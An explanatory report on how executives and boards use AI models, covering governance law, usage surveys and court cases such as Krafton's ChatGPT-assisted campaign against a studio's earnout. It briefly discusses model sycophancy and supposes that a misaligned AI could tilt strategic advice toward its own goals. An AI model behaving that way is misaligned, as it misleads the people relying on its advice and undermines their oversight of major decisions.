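# AI in corporate boardrooms and executive strategic decision-making

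## Who sets a company's strategy, and where can an AI model enter the decision?

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents. Chief executives now ask them to test a strategy or weigh an investment, and directors use them to work through board papers, the confidential documents that management sends before a meeting. Most board decisions are based on these papers. In each company a small group decides capital allocation, meaning which projects, acquisitions or assets the company spends money on, so advice to this group can affect how large sums are spent. How much influence the advice has depends on how the company divides its decisions.

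### Who decides what

In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, shareholders own a company but do not run it, according to Open Casebook, a collection of law-teaching materials. Shareholders elect the directors, can normally remove them by majority vote, and must approve some major transactions. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. This includes setting long-term plans and strategies and hiring and firing senior executives, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. The chief executive runs the company between board meetings and, in practice, brings the board most of what it approves. Investment banks, lawyers and consultants advise but do not vote. A controlling shareholder, who has enough votes to elect the board, can change this division of power, sometimes through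 dual-class shares that carry unequal votes.

Directors who are not executives work part-time. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports that the average board of a listed US company has about ten members and that an independent director spends a little over 300 hours a year on the role, or less than eight full working weeks. Much of that time goes on reading. *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), guidance from a British governance institute and a seller of board software, reports that the average pack of board papers runs to 220 pages and would take between seven and 20 hours to read. It gives an anecdotal estimate that directors spend about four hours on the pack, or roughly a minute a page.

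Management writes the board's papers and so chooses what the board sees. Lack of time only partly explains why directors know less than management. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, the economists Adams and Ferreira (2007) modelled a chief executive who gets better advice by telling the board more but also invites closer monitoring. Such an executive may prefer to share less with a tough, independent board. Some of the gap is also deliberate. *AI use by directors and boards*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, warns that directors who receive layers of operational detail start to do management's job and take on more legal risk.

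Jørgensen (2026) argues in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that AI will narrow the gap between directors and management, because directors can now do analysis that only management had the staff for. This is partly right, since a director can use a model to compare the company with its competitors from public filings without anyone's permission. But on the company's own affairs, the model can work only from the documents the director holds. If management picked those documents, the model just helps the director read management's selection faster.

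### How a language model produces advice

A developer trains a large network of adjustable numbers to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. Further training makes the model more likely to produce answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. When an executive types a question, the model receives a prompt containing the question, any attached documents and any instructions from the software vendor. It uses the prompt and the answer so far to compute a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the answer and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so two directors who ask the same question may get different wording and occasionally a different recommendation.

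Many current AI systems search the web, run calculations and work through intermediate steps before they answer, which catches many mistakes. These steps don't guarantee that a well-written answer is accurate. A human analyst who writes a clear, well-ordered paper has usually understood the material, so readers have learned to treat good prose as a sign of good work. But a model can state an invented market share as confidently as a real one. The AICD lists among the main dangers for directors that AI can appear "deceptively competent even when inaccurate".

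Wrong facts can be checked, but sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, is harder to spot. A chief executive who asks why a deal makes sense will tend to get reasons why it does. A model's advice can also have a lean, a systematic tilt towards some options, whatever the cause, even when every fact in it is correct. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could tilt its advice to serve those goals.

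### One acquisition, from first idea to minutes

Suppose a listed maker of hospital equipment is thinking of buying a smaller rival. A few analysts begin by researching the rival's accounts, its patents, and other firms the company might buy instead. A language model could read the filings and draw up a first list of targets in an afternoon. The company may never consider a firm that the model leaves off. The analyst who typed the request would know that a model had drawn up the list, and so would anyone with access to the usage logs, but the company would have no logs if the analyst used a personal account.

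The chief executive and a few colleagues then set out the options. They could buy the rival, license its technology, build a competing product or keep the cash. A chief executive can talk this through with a model in private, leaving only a chat history. The board will probably see one proposal and a paragraph on the alternatives. A model's lean toward one option can influence the decision more here than at any later step, because directors can question the option in front of them far more easily than one dropped two months earlier.

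Next the finance team estimates what the rival is worth, usually by forecasting the cash it will produce and discounting the later years. The simplest formula is C / (*r* − *g*), where C is next year's cash flow, *g* is the rate at which it grows for ever and *r* is the discount rate, which reflects risk. If C is $10 million and *r* is 9%, growth of 2% a year gives a value of about $143 million, and growth of 3% gives about $167 million. Raising the growth rate by one percentage point therefore raises the price the company can justify by a sixth. An AI model could suggest the growth rate, build the spreadsheet or compare the result with past deals. Colleagues who review the spreadsheet would see the growth rate but quite possibly not know that an AI model had suggested it.

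An investment bank may then supply a fairness opinion, a letter stating that the price is fair from a financial point of view. Banks base these letters largely on management's forecasts, so errors in the forecasts carry over into the opinion. Potter Anderson's *McPadden v. Sidhu*, a law firm's summary of a 2008 Delaware case, describes directors who left the sale of a subsidiary to a vice-president who was interested in buying it. They relied on a fairness opinion based on numbers that management had prepared under the vice-president's direction. The court was deciding only whether the claim could proceed, and it held that this and the board's other failures amounted to a showing of gross negligence. The bias in that case came from a person whose interest the directors could have noticed. If a forecast's growth rate came from a chatbot, directors would have no such interest to alert them.

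A manager writes the board paper, an executive sponsors it, and the company secretary, the officer who organises the board's meetings, adds it to the pack. Pantelides says AI can help at this stage by, for example, flagging gaps in the argument, cutting a long report to fit the template and drafting the executive summary. A director with four hours to read the pack is most likely to read the summary, and perhaps only the author would know that a model had drafted it. One company's governance staff told Pantelides that they collect papers without reviewing them, and that the executives who should check the content generally lack the time. Pantelides recommends that authors disclose their use of AI and that the presenting executive take responsibility for every word, but readers have no reliable way to detect undisclosed use.

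Directors prepare with the same kinds of software. The AICD describes a hypothetical board that is considering an acquisition in Asia and uses a model that searches only the company's own records. The directors learn from it that an earlier board looked at a similar deal before any of them joined, and they ask management for a further paper. *Using AI on board papers* (Bolton, 2026) reports that Telstra, the Australian telecoms company, gave its board a purpose-built tool this year and required directors to complete training first. Elsewhere, directors often use personal accounts that no one else can see. Valeska Bloch, a technology lawyer Bolton interviewed, calls such unauthorised use the most common mistake she sees directors make with AI. It may be widespread, since 82% of 104 US public company directors surveyed had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, according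 to Thompson Coburn's *Directors' Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026).

The AICD also foresees the questions directors put to their AI tools feeding into the model that management uses to write the next board papers. It expects this to improve the papers. Management would also learn in advance what each director tends to ask.

At the meeting, the directors debate and vote. If the purchase is a merger, the Delaware Code's *§ 251. Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* requires a resolution from the board of each company. A model could answer questions in front of everyone, for instance on how regulators treated similar deals. The AICD advises chairs to let directors speak before anyone prompts the model, because the first opinion a group hears pulls later ones towards it. This is the most visible step, but probably the one where a model changes least, because the directors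 received the options and the price in the board papers before the meeting.

An officer then records the proceedings. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026) reports that companies increasingly use AI note-taking tools, in some cases for board meetings. Participants will normally know they are being recorded, because some jurisdictions require everyone's consent. Clifford Chance advises boards to approve the minutes as the official record and then delete the underlying AI material in line with company policy. Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) adds that keeping a full transcript alongside the minutes could lead to claims that someone sanitised them, and that a court may order the company to hand over directors' prompts. Goodwin therefore recommends deleting on a fixed schedule, but stopping whenever litigation requires the company to preserve its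 records. This is sensible protection against lawsuits, but it means that when there is no such litigation, companies routinely delete the best evidence of what a model contributed.

### The duty of care and the business judgment rule

Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. They need to read only what is material to the decision, but they must read management's information critically. Delaware's judges look at how much time the directors had, what they reviewed and how critically, and whether they took expert advice. If the directors meet that standard, act in good faith and most of them have no conflicting interest, the business judgment rule applies, and a court will not second-guess the decision even if it turns out badly. According to the State of Delaware, the rule exists because shareholders want directors to take sensible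 risks, and directors who feared a lawsuit after every failure would take few. Directors therefore breach the duty only through gross negligence, which means departing drastically from what a careful director would do. Even then, a company's charter may free them from paying damages.

*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1985, is the classic case of a board that failed to exercise due care. Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of Trans Union, called a meeting and told the directors for the first time that he had found a buyer for the company. The case note *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule* recounts that they approved the sale after two hours, relying solely on his account of the deal. The court held them personally liable.

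The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, on its officers and employees, or on outside experts whom the company selected with reasonable care. Goodwin argues that raw AI output fits none of these categories, because the protection assumes a source whom the board can question and who is accountable for mistakes. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, agrees and concludes that directors have to rely on the people who check the output. A director could therefore rely on an AI-generated forecast that the finance director has tested and adopted, but probably not on the same forecast if a board member pasted it from a chatbot just before the meeting. These are lawyers' interpretations, not court rulings, though they follow the statute's wording closely.

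Bloch told Bolton that directors' duty to act on an informed basis may also come to require them to use AI in certain situations, if it can materially improve the analysis available to them.

Either way, under the business judgment rule, courts examine how directors decided far more than what they decided. The hospital-equipment board could question the proposal for days, pay for a second valuation, vote in good faith and still overpay because the advice behind the proposal was biased towards buying. The rule would protect that decision, so a claim for breach of the duty of care would do little to correct the error.

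### Tool, adviser or holder of decision rights

An AI model is a tool when it transcribes a meeting or finds a clause in a contract, because a person sets the task and can check the result against a source. It acts as an adviser when it ranks options or assesses a price, because the user must then weigh a judgement that can't be checked against a source. It holds decision rights when its output takes effect without a person's approval, for example if it could commit money within limits set by the board.

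An AI model cannot be a director of a Delaware corporation, because the Delaware Code requires every director to be a natural person. Executives can still delegate smaller decisions to software. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland tells boards to check that accountability is clear for actions that AI initiates or assists. People make the final decision in all the board uses of AI that the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) describes.

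An adviser or AI model can gain a decision-maker's influence without any change in its formal role when people defer to it, accepting its conclusions without forming an independent view. A board that approves whatever the model recommends still has the legal right to decide but no longer exercises it. Its minutes could look the same as those of a board that debated the matter, since both would record a motion and a majority in favour.

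## How many executives and directors use AI models, and for what?

Surveys published in 2026 put the use of AI in board work at anywhere from 8% to 92%. The figures differ mainly because some sponsors asked directors what they do themselves, while others asked whether the board has an approved tool. Private use now seems common, at least in the United States, but few boards have approved a tool.

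### What directors say they do

OnBoard (2026), a company that sells board software, reports the highest figure. In its survey of 531 people who sit on boards or help to run them, which closed on 1 June 2026, 92% of the directors had used AI for board work in the previous six months. Even a single question to ChatGPT would count. The sample extends well beyond large companies. Nonprofit directors most often used AI for minutes (71%), and OnBoard explains that on small nonprofit boards one person may be director, administrator and executive at once. OnBoard does not explain how it recruited its respondents, so people already interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

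OnBoard reports that AI use rose from 69% in 2025, but this may compare all respondents in 2025 with directors alone in 2026. Its table of tools shows that 31% of respondents used no AI in 2025 and 10% used none in 2026, so use among all respondents would have risen from 69% to about 90%.

Diligent, another seller of board software, ran a similar survey with Corporate Board Member, which covers US boards. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reports that 82% of US public company directors use AI, the figure Thompson Coburn quotes, up from 66% in 2025. *A pulse check on AI in the boardroom* (Ciccarelli, 2026) divides the 66% into 10% who used AI regularly, 25% who used it sometimes or for certain tasks, and 31% who were dabbling. It describes the poll as a focus-group-style survey of a select group, so neither 66% nor 82% is a reliable estimate for directors in general.

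### What boards have approved

*Global Governance Pulse* (2026), a survey by the stock exchange operator Nasdaq, which also sells governance software, draws on 701 responses from November and December 2025, 73% of them from board members. Nasdaq asked whether the respondent's board used AI tools for its work, and the only "yes" option was that the board used tools the organisation had approved. Eight percent chose it, 46% said their board was evaluating tools, 34% said it had no plans to adopt any within a year, and 12% were unsure. No option accurately described a director who used a personal ChatGPT account on a board without an approved tool.

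A separate Nasdaq study from May 2026 found that 10% of respondents were using AI in connection with board work, 46% were exploring, testing or planning its use, and 40% had no such plans. Fasken, a Canadian law firm, summarises the results without giving the sample or the exact question, so it's hard to tell whether the 10% includes private use. Fasken also quotes Nasdaq as acknowledging that, by some accounts, about two-thirds of board members use AI in their role.

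The audit and consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 92 public and 14 private companies in March and April 2026 for *Board use of AI* (2026), working with the Society for Corporate Governance, a membership body for company secretaries and in-house lawyers. The respondents, mostly governance staff, answered for their boards. Among public company respondents, 71% did not know whether directors had used AI for meeting-related work in the previous six months. Some who did know of AI use suggested in comments that it was by management or governance staff preparing the papers, not directors reading them. And 47% said their company did not expressly support AI in board and committee work, which could mean either that the company banned it or that the board had never discussed it.

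| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnBoard, closed June 2026 | 531 directors, executives and governance staff | Any AI use for board work in six months | 92% of directors | Board software |
| Nolen, June 2026 | 104 US public company directors | Any generative AI use for board work in six months | 82% | Board software (Diligent) |
| Nasdaq, November–December 2025 | 701 people, 73% of them board members | Board uses approved AI tools | 8% | Stock exchange and board software |
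| Nasdaq study of May 2026, in Fasken | Sample not given | Current AI use in connection with board work | 10% | Stock exchange and board software |
| Deloitte, March–April 2026 | Governance staff at 106 companies | Board's AI use, as far as staff knew | 71% at public companies unsure | Audit and consulting |

### Why the results differ

All of these results could be accurate. Suppose a director puts a board paper into her own ChatGPT account before each meeting. OnBoard and Diligent would count her as a user, but Nasdaq's question wouldn't cover her use, and the company secretary who answered Deloitte's survey probably wouldn't know about it. Timing explains little of the gap, because Diligent's 66% and Nasdaq's 8% come from surveys only a few months apart.

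The sponsors' interests deserve some suspicion, because a finding that directors use unapproved tools helps sell approved ones. OnBoard promoted its 92% figure in a paid article on Fortune's website, *Most boards have no AI policy*. But Nasdaq also sells board software and reported the lowest figure, so the wording of the question probably matters more than who paid for the survey.

Directors may also know little about each other's habits. Nolen reports that 49% had heard of board members using publicly available AI tools for board work, yet 96% knew of no case of someone putting board materials into an unapproved tool. Both could be true if directors ask public chatbots only general questions. But roughly 30% had used generative AI to summarise board books or meeting materials, and 54% said their company gave directors no guidance on AI, so some confidential papers have probably ended up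 in unapproved tools.

Other surveys measure discussion of AI or opinions about it, not how many executives and directors use it. *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) reports that 98% of mid-market companies have discussed involving AI in board decisions, based on a survey of about 400 directors and executives by Board Intelligence, which sells board software. It describes 49% as discussing which parts of decision-making to delegate to AI, while *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes what appears to be the same 49% as reviewing which decisions people should keep. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) reports the views of 351 chief executives and 274 directors on their companies' adoption of AI, not their own use of it.

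### How many boards have a policy

The surveys agree more closely on policies. OnBoard found that 38% of respondents' boards had no AI policy, 25% were developing one, and only 6% enforced one with signatures and reviews. Diligent's survey also found 6% with a formal policy specific to the board. In Deloitte's survey, 51% of public companies had no board-specific policy, guidance or governance practice, and only 8% expected directors to check AI output for accuracy or have a person review it. Existing rules more often cover confidentiality and which tools directors may use, so they protect the company's documents but do little to stop directors from accepting bad answers.

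In OnBoard's survey, 88% of respondents whose boards enforced a written AI policy said their board had become more effective over the past year, compared with 55% of those with no policy. These are self-ratings, and only 32 respondents had an enforced policy. OnBoard argues that having a policy makes boards better, but well-run boards may just be more likely to write one. OnBoard also notes that boards with an enforced policy are more likely to be corporate and larger.

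### How executives use AI in strategic decisions

*Inside the C-Suite* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on executives. Its publisher, the Capgemini Research Institute, is part of a consultancy that sells AI services. The institute surveyed 500 senior executives, including 100 chief executives, in August and September 2025. All worked for companies with annual revenue above $10 billion, according to Capgemini's *In a shift from AI hype to AI realism*, so the results may not apply to smaller firms.

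The institute asked whether executives used AI to inform strategic decisions such as acquisitions, major investments and entry into new markets. Of the 500 executives, 17% used it actively, meaning as standard practice at several stages of a decision. Another 42% used it selectively, in isolated decisions, and 31% were experimenting. Active use was also 17% among chief executives, but 10% among executives outside technology roles. The institute counted older machine-learning systems, such as dashboards that predict earnings, as AI, so the share using language models this way can't be higher and may be lower.

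Most of this use takes place away from colleagues. Only 7% of executives said AI was in active use in all their group meetings, and 23% said it was in some. Capgemini Research Institute cites an SAP study in which 54% of senior executives admitted hiding their AI habits. If chief executives are equally secretive, a board may not know that a model helped shape the strategy it is reviewing.

Twenty-nine percent of the executives used AI mainly to extend or challenge their strategic thinking. Most of the rest used it mainly for research, analysis and routine writing. Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, is one of the more enthusiastic users. He asks AI about market trends while planning and drafts a strategy with colleagues. He then has AI compare the draft with competitors' plans, give it a letter grade and suggest improvements.

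*AI for CEOs* (Barton, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), an article from the consultancy BCG, reviewed public statements about 15 well-known chief executives and found six common uses of AI: learning a new subject quickly, preparing for important conversations, condensing complex information, testing their own thinking, expressing ideas more clearly, and checking how they spend their time. Some asked AI to assign probabilities or name risks that human advisers might be too polite to raise. Because the review covers only 15 executives who chose to talk about their AI use, it doesn't show how common these uses are, and the executives may have left out uses that would embarrass them.

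### Which models they use

OnBoard reports the share of respondents who use each tool for board work. The figures cover everyone surveyed, including administrators, and many respondents use more than one tool.

| Tool | Share in 2026 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58% | 48% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 53% | 32% |
| Gemini | 28% | 11% |
| Claude | 24% | 7% |
| Grok | 11% | 4% |
| Perplexity | 8% | 6% |
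| DeepSeek | 8% | 3% |

In 2026, 60% used at least two tools, up from 39% a year earlier. Fewer than a quarter of directors had used an AI tool built for boards. OnBoard treats ChatGPT and Copilot as consumer products that put board papers at risk, but whether they are depends on the account. Many companies license Copilot for their staff under their own security terms, and Ciccarelli classes it as a closed system. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the use is unapproved.

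### From summaries to arguing against a deal

Summarising is the most common use in most of these surveys. OnBoard found that 54% of directors who used AI had it summarise board books, reports or other documents, rising to 62% among directors of commercial organisations. In Diligent's survey, roughly 30% of all directors used it for summaries, or about 37% of those who used AI. Among the 8% of Nasdaq's respondents whose boards had an approved tool, 71% reported using it for summaries and 57% for minutes. Summarising involves judging what matters, and a director who reads only the summary will not see a warning that the model left out.

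Directors also use models to prepare questions and responses. A third of OnBoard's AI-using directors had AI anticipate the board's questions and prepare responses. In Diligent's survey, 37% of directors on a risk committee used AI to draft or refine questions for management, compared with 20% of other directors. Capgemini Research Institute cites a *Harvard Business Review* example of a Swiss chair who gave ChatGPT board materials before meetings and asked for discussion questions and decision options. Asking for options goes further than asking for questions because it can change what the board considers.

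Forecasting and deal selection are less common. In the August 2025 poll that Ciccarelli describes, 17% of directors who use AI said they use it to screen acquisitions, and 13% said they use it for predictive analysis. Deloitte found that only four of 33 large public companies (12%) reported that AI supports the board's work on strategy, and no mid-sized company did. Diligent Institute reports that 66% of boards use AI but only 3% have fully integrated it into risk oversight and strategic decisions.

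The most adversarial uses appear only in anecdotes. Birchall reports that one chief executive has AI play an activist investor, a shareholder who buys a stake to campaign for changes. A director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks AI to argue against every deal. The head of Diligent told Birchall that this spares boards awkward arguments, and that some executives rehearse difficult meetings with digital replicas of their colleagues. He sells such software, and Birchall names neither the chief executive nor the director. Still, asking for objections is a sensible guard against sycophancy. But a model told to oppose every deal will find objections to good ones too, so directors still have to judge which objections matter.

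In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its boardroom work, according to Birchall, who cites *The Times*. An AI agent is a system that can carry out a task over several steps. Birchall says executives and directors use it to plan agendas, analyse material before high-level meetings and reduce human bias. Chandler reports that Lloyds uses Board Intelligence's tools, mainly to analyse and summarise documents for executives, and that the bank might add bias detection later. Chandler also interviewed a senior director at Board Intelligence, which makes this narrower description more credible. In both accounts, the agent helps people prepare and makes no decisions itself.

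### How often a model changes a decision

None of these surveys measured how often a model changed what an executive or board decided. Capgemini Research Institute came closest by asking executives how they tend to respond when AI contradicts their judgement. 1% said they follow the AI's recommendation and 16% said they override it. Another 27% discuss it with their team, 39% work through the reasoning with the AI, and 17% have it redo the analysis or produce a new recommendation.

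The 1% figure is weak evidence that AI has little influence. Executives have reasons to describe themselves as independent, and the question covers only open disagreement. If a model suggests acquisition targets before an executive has formed a view, it can shape the decision without any disagreement. The institute also found that 47% of executives said AI had at least noticeably improved the quality of their decisions, but they were judging their own decisions.

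According to Capgemini Research Institute, the investment firm General Atlantic has a non-voting AI on its investing committee that agrees with the human members 80–90% of the time. That rate doesn't show whether the AI persuaded them or they would have reached the same view anyway.

A company could see whether directors change their minds after consulting a model by having them write down their preferred option before and after. The Australian Institute of Company Directors advises that directors speak before anyone prompts the model. Following this advice would provide the "before" part of this record, but only for directors who had not already asked a chatbot at home.

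## What have courts found when company leaders relied on a chatbot?

Lawsuits can show in more detail than surveys how a leader used a chatbot, because the parties have to hand over their messages and answer questions under oath. Three judgments from 2026 deal with AI and company leaders. In Delaware, a judge found that a company had followed most of a plan its chief executive got from ChatGPT, and had broken a contract in the process. In New South Wales, two directors used ChatGPT to try to push out a third, and the court ordered the sale of their company. In a case about an Australian casino group, a federal judge commented on how directors should use AI, although the events in dispute happened before ChatGPT existed. None of the judges had to decide whether a director who trusts a chatbot breaches the duty of care.

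### Krafton and the $250 million earnout

Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that makes *Subnautica*, in October 2021. It paid $500 million upfront and promised up to $250 million more as an earnout, a payment to the sellers that depends on how the business performs after the sale. Under the formula Vice Chancellor Will (2026) gives in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, reaching the cap at about $150 million. Within that range, a successful game would cost Krafton about three times the revenue it brought in. Revenue that arrived after the earnout period ended, in December 2025 or June 2026, would not increase the earnout.

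An expert witness testified that this gave Krafton a financial reason to delay new games. The sellers' main protection was a clause that left founders Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire and studio head Ted Gill in control of operations, including launch dates. The contract let Krafton fire them only for serious misconduct, such as a felony, fraud or intentional dishonesty.

In May 2025 the studio was preparing to release *Subnautica 2* that August in early access, which means selling an unfinished game and improving it with players' feedback. Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million in its base case and $242.2 million in its best case, while valuing the studio at about $93.5 million. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the acquisition and thought the company had overpaid. He feared that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover" and began to explore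 options, including firing the three executives.

On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that firing them for cause would probably not remove the earnout and could expose Krafton to a lawsuit and reputational damage. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger credit this warning to Krafton's legal team in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, but the opinion quotes it from Park's own message. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He complained to Park that it was "a contract under which we can only be dragged around".

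Kim kept asking ChatGPT for advice and, at its suggestion, set up an internal task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. When he asked what Krafton should do if the talks failed, ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which he forwarded to Richard Yoon, his head of strategy and operations. It recommended presenting the dispute as one about quality and fans' trust, and taking control of the studio's publishing rights and access to its code. It also covered a freeze on the earnout, legal preparations, payments to keep key staff, and a mix of hard and soft pressure to win over moderates inside the studio.

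Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. On 12 June it posted a message on the studio's websites that told fans it had asked Cleveland and McGuire to lead the game again, and falsely claimed that they were considering it. Kim had suggested that ChatGPT draft the message. Krafton also locked the studio out of its publishing account on Steam, the largest store for its PC games, so Gill could no longer release *Subnautica 2*. The legal department sent the founders a letter of demands and began collecting material about Cleveland's film projects.

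Talks on a buyout stalled, and on 27 June Yoon told Kim that a takeover might be easier. "Set a date," Kim replied. Four days later Krafton sent all three executives termination letters, and the only reason it gave was their plan to release the game too early. It also replaced them on the studio's board and appointed a part-time chief executive who had never played any of the studio's games.

### The ruling and the settlement

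By trial, Krafton had dropped its original reason for the firings. It argued instead that the founders had secretly semi-retired and that all three executives had downloaded large amounts of company data. Will rejected both arguments. Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles for more than a year, and the executives had downloaded the files to protect the studio's work, kept them confidential and returned them. PC Gamer's *In a wild turn for the Subnautica 2 lawsuit* quotes the judge's conclusion that "Krafton went searching for a pretext."

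Will reinstated Gill, though not the founders, and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. Will also barred Krafton from using the studio's board to block the release, and extended the earnout period by 258 days, the length of Gill's absence, to 15 September 2026. A second phase of the case was to decide whether Krafton owed damages.

That phase never reached a judgment. According to Gamereactor's *Court ruling puts Ted Gill back in charge of Subnautica 2*, Krafton said in March that it disagreed with the ruling and was evaluating its options, but there is no report of an appeal. Parreno (2026), in *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated*, recounts that the two sides kept fighting over the launch. The game came out in early access on 14 May and sold more than four million copies. The parties settled on 1 July. Holt (2026), in *Messy Subnautica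 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*, reports that the settlement ended all proceedings, that the studio's whole staff will receive bonuses in three yearly instalments, and that Gill is leaving.

D'Angelo reports in *Krafton Agrees to Pay Bonuses to Entire Staff of Subnautica 2 Dev* that the original earnout covered the three executives and people who worked at the studio when Krafton bought it. Gill told Bloomberg that the developers would be "compensated significantly more" than under the 2021 deal. If so, Krafton's campaign was a costly failure, but Gill had reason to present the settlement favourably. Krafton did not disclose the terms, according to the Korean news report *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (문, 2026), so outsiders can't compare the two sums.

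### Did ChatGPT lead Kim, or did Kim lead ChatGPT?

Kim mostly led the exchange with ChatGPT. Before consulting it, he already wanted to avoid the earnout and was considering dismissals. Its first answer was consistent with Park's warning, so an executive who deferred to the model might have given up. Kim instead asked it how to proceed. Some executives in the Capgemini Research Institute's survey described a similar habit of having AI redo work that contradicted them.

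ChatGPT still made a difference. Kim began with a grievance, and a colleague had advised him that firing people would gain him little. Within days he had a task force and a list of practical steps, and his staff carried out most of them. ChatGPT's role is better described as amplification than steering, because it made Kim more able to pursue an aim he already had. Amplification can do as much damage, and here it probably helped turn a weak legal position into a proven breach of contract.

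*The price of free legal advice* (2026), in the Queensland Law Society's magazine *QLS Proctor*, argues that ChatGPT will produce a confident, plausible strategy for almost any prompt and will not mention that the strategy breaches a contract. That overstates what happened in the Krafton case, where ChatGPT told Kim that the earnout would be hard to cancel and included seeking outside advice in its plan. But after giving Kim a discouraging answer, ChatGPT still gave him a detailed plan without his having to persuade anyone. A human adviser might have asked why he wanted to continue before helping him.

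Human advisers did not stop Kim either. Krafton's lawyers wrote the letter to the founders, and Yoon helped run the takeover. One employee, Thiago Oliveira, told a colleague in May that he was starting to think people were looking for excuses not to pay. Kim might well have found a similar plan without ChatGPT, perhaps more slowly.

Kim's prompts are missing from the evidence. He admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about cancelling the earnout. The judge could describe ChatGPT's answer about the earnout because Kim had complained about it to Park, and could quote the no-deal plan because Kim had sent it to Yoon. Without the prompts, it is unclear whether Kim asked how to put pressure on the founders or asked an open question and ChatGPT came up with the Steam lockout by itself. In the second case, the model had more influence on the strategy than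 the surviving messages show.

### Two directors against a third

The dispute at Lanmar, a Canberra engineering and consulting firm, was much smaller, but here ChatGPT seems to have misled its users about the kind of problem they had. Three holding companies owned equal shares in the firm. Martin Drebber controlled one and Drew Landes another, according to Sladen Legal's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*. Drebber and a fellow director, Peter O'Connor, thought the directors were not sharing the work fairly and asked ChatGPT how to force Landes out. Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* reports that ChatGPT treated this as an employment law matter and drew up a "resolution framework" that included managing Landes's performance.

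An employer can put an employee through a performance process, but Landes was a director whose holding company owned a third of the business, and company law gives shareholders protection that employees don't have. In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, decided in July 2026, the New South Wales Supreme Court found oppression, the legal term for conduct that is unfair to a shareholder. It ordered the sale of the company, so the two directors who had tried to remove Landes lost control of what would happen to their own shares.

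Like Kim in the Krafton case, Drebber and O'Connor already had a goal when they turned to the chatbot. But ChatGPT's first answer to Kim was broadly right, and he went ahead despite it, whereas their answer was wrong from the start and they apparently did not know enough law to notice. A company lawyer would probably have caught the mistake in the first conversation.

### What an Australian judge said about AI and board papers

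In *ASIC v Bekier*, Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, sued former leaders of the casino operator Star Entertainment over how they had handled the risk of money laundering and other crime. In March 2026 Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former general counsel, Paula Martin, had breached their duties. The law firm Ashurst reports that ASIC failed to prove any part of its case against the non-executive directors.

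Lee also wrote about AI, saying that "the use of technology may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment," according to AAP's *Warning to boards as ex Star boss raked over the coals*. Ashurst takes the wider message to be that AI cannot replace real engagement with board materials and that directors should use it openly and under formal policies. That message applies to the private use of AI that surveys keep finding.

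Shadow AI Watch (2026), an unsigned website, describes these passages as the first substantial comments by an Australian court on directors' use of generative AI, and says they deserve more attention than law firms have given them. Practice Source's *Australia* (2026), which reposts a report by the broadcaster ABC, dates the breaches to between 2017 and 2019, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Lee was therefore giving guidance, not ruling on anyone's use of a chatbot. Later courts can treat the remarks as persuasive but don't have to follow them, though the remarks may well influence boards.

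The court's ruling on when directors can rely on management may matter more for AI. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that the non-executive directors could rely on the chief executive and general counsel to bring serious risks to them, but neither executive did. Some relevant information was in the board packs, though management had sometimes buried it in appendices or played it down. An AI tool might find such a warning, which would give a director who saw it reason to question management and make it harder to rely on management's silence. A tool that missed the warning might just make the director more confident.

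### Section 141(e) and the problem of relying on software

In the United States, the rule closest to this part of *Bekier* is section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, which protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on officers or on experts whom the company chose with care. Its wording matters for AI because an outside expert must be a "person" whom the director reasonably believes to be competent in the matter, and the people relied on must present their information to the corporation.

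A chatbot that a director consults at home fails several of these conditions. It is not a person in the ordinary legal sense, nobody has presented its answer to the corporation, and the director, not the corporation, chose it. A board that carefully picks and tests an official AI tool solves the selection problem, but the tool is still not a person. The argument that an AI summary becomes a company record once it is in the board portal seems weak, because otherwise a company could turn any unchecked opinion into protected advice by filing it.

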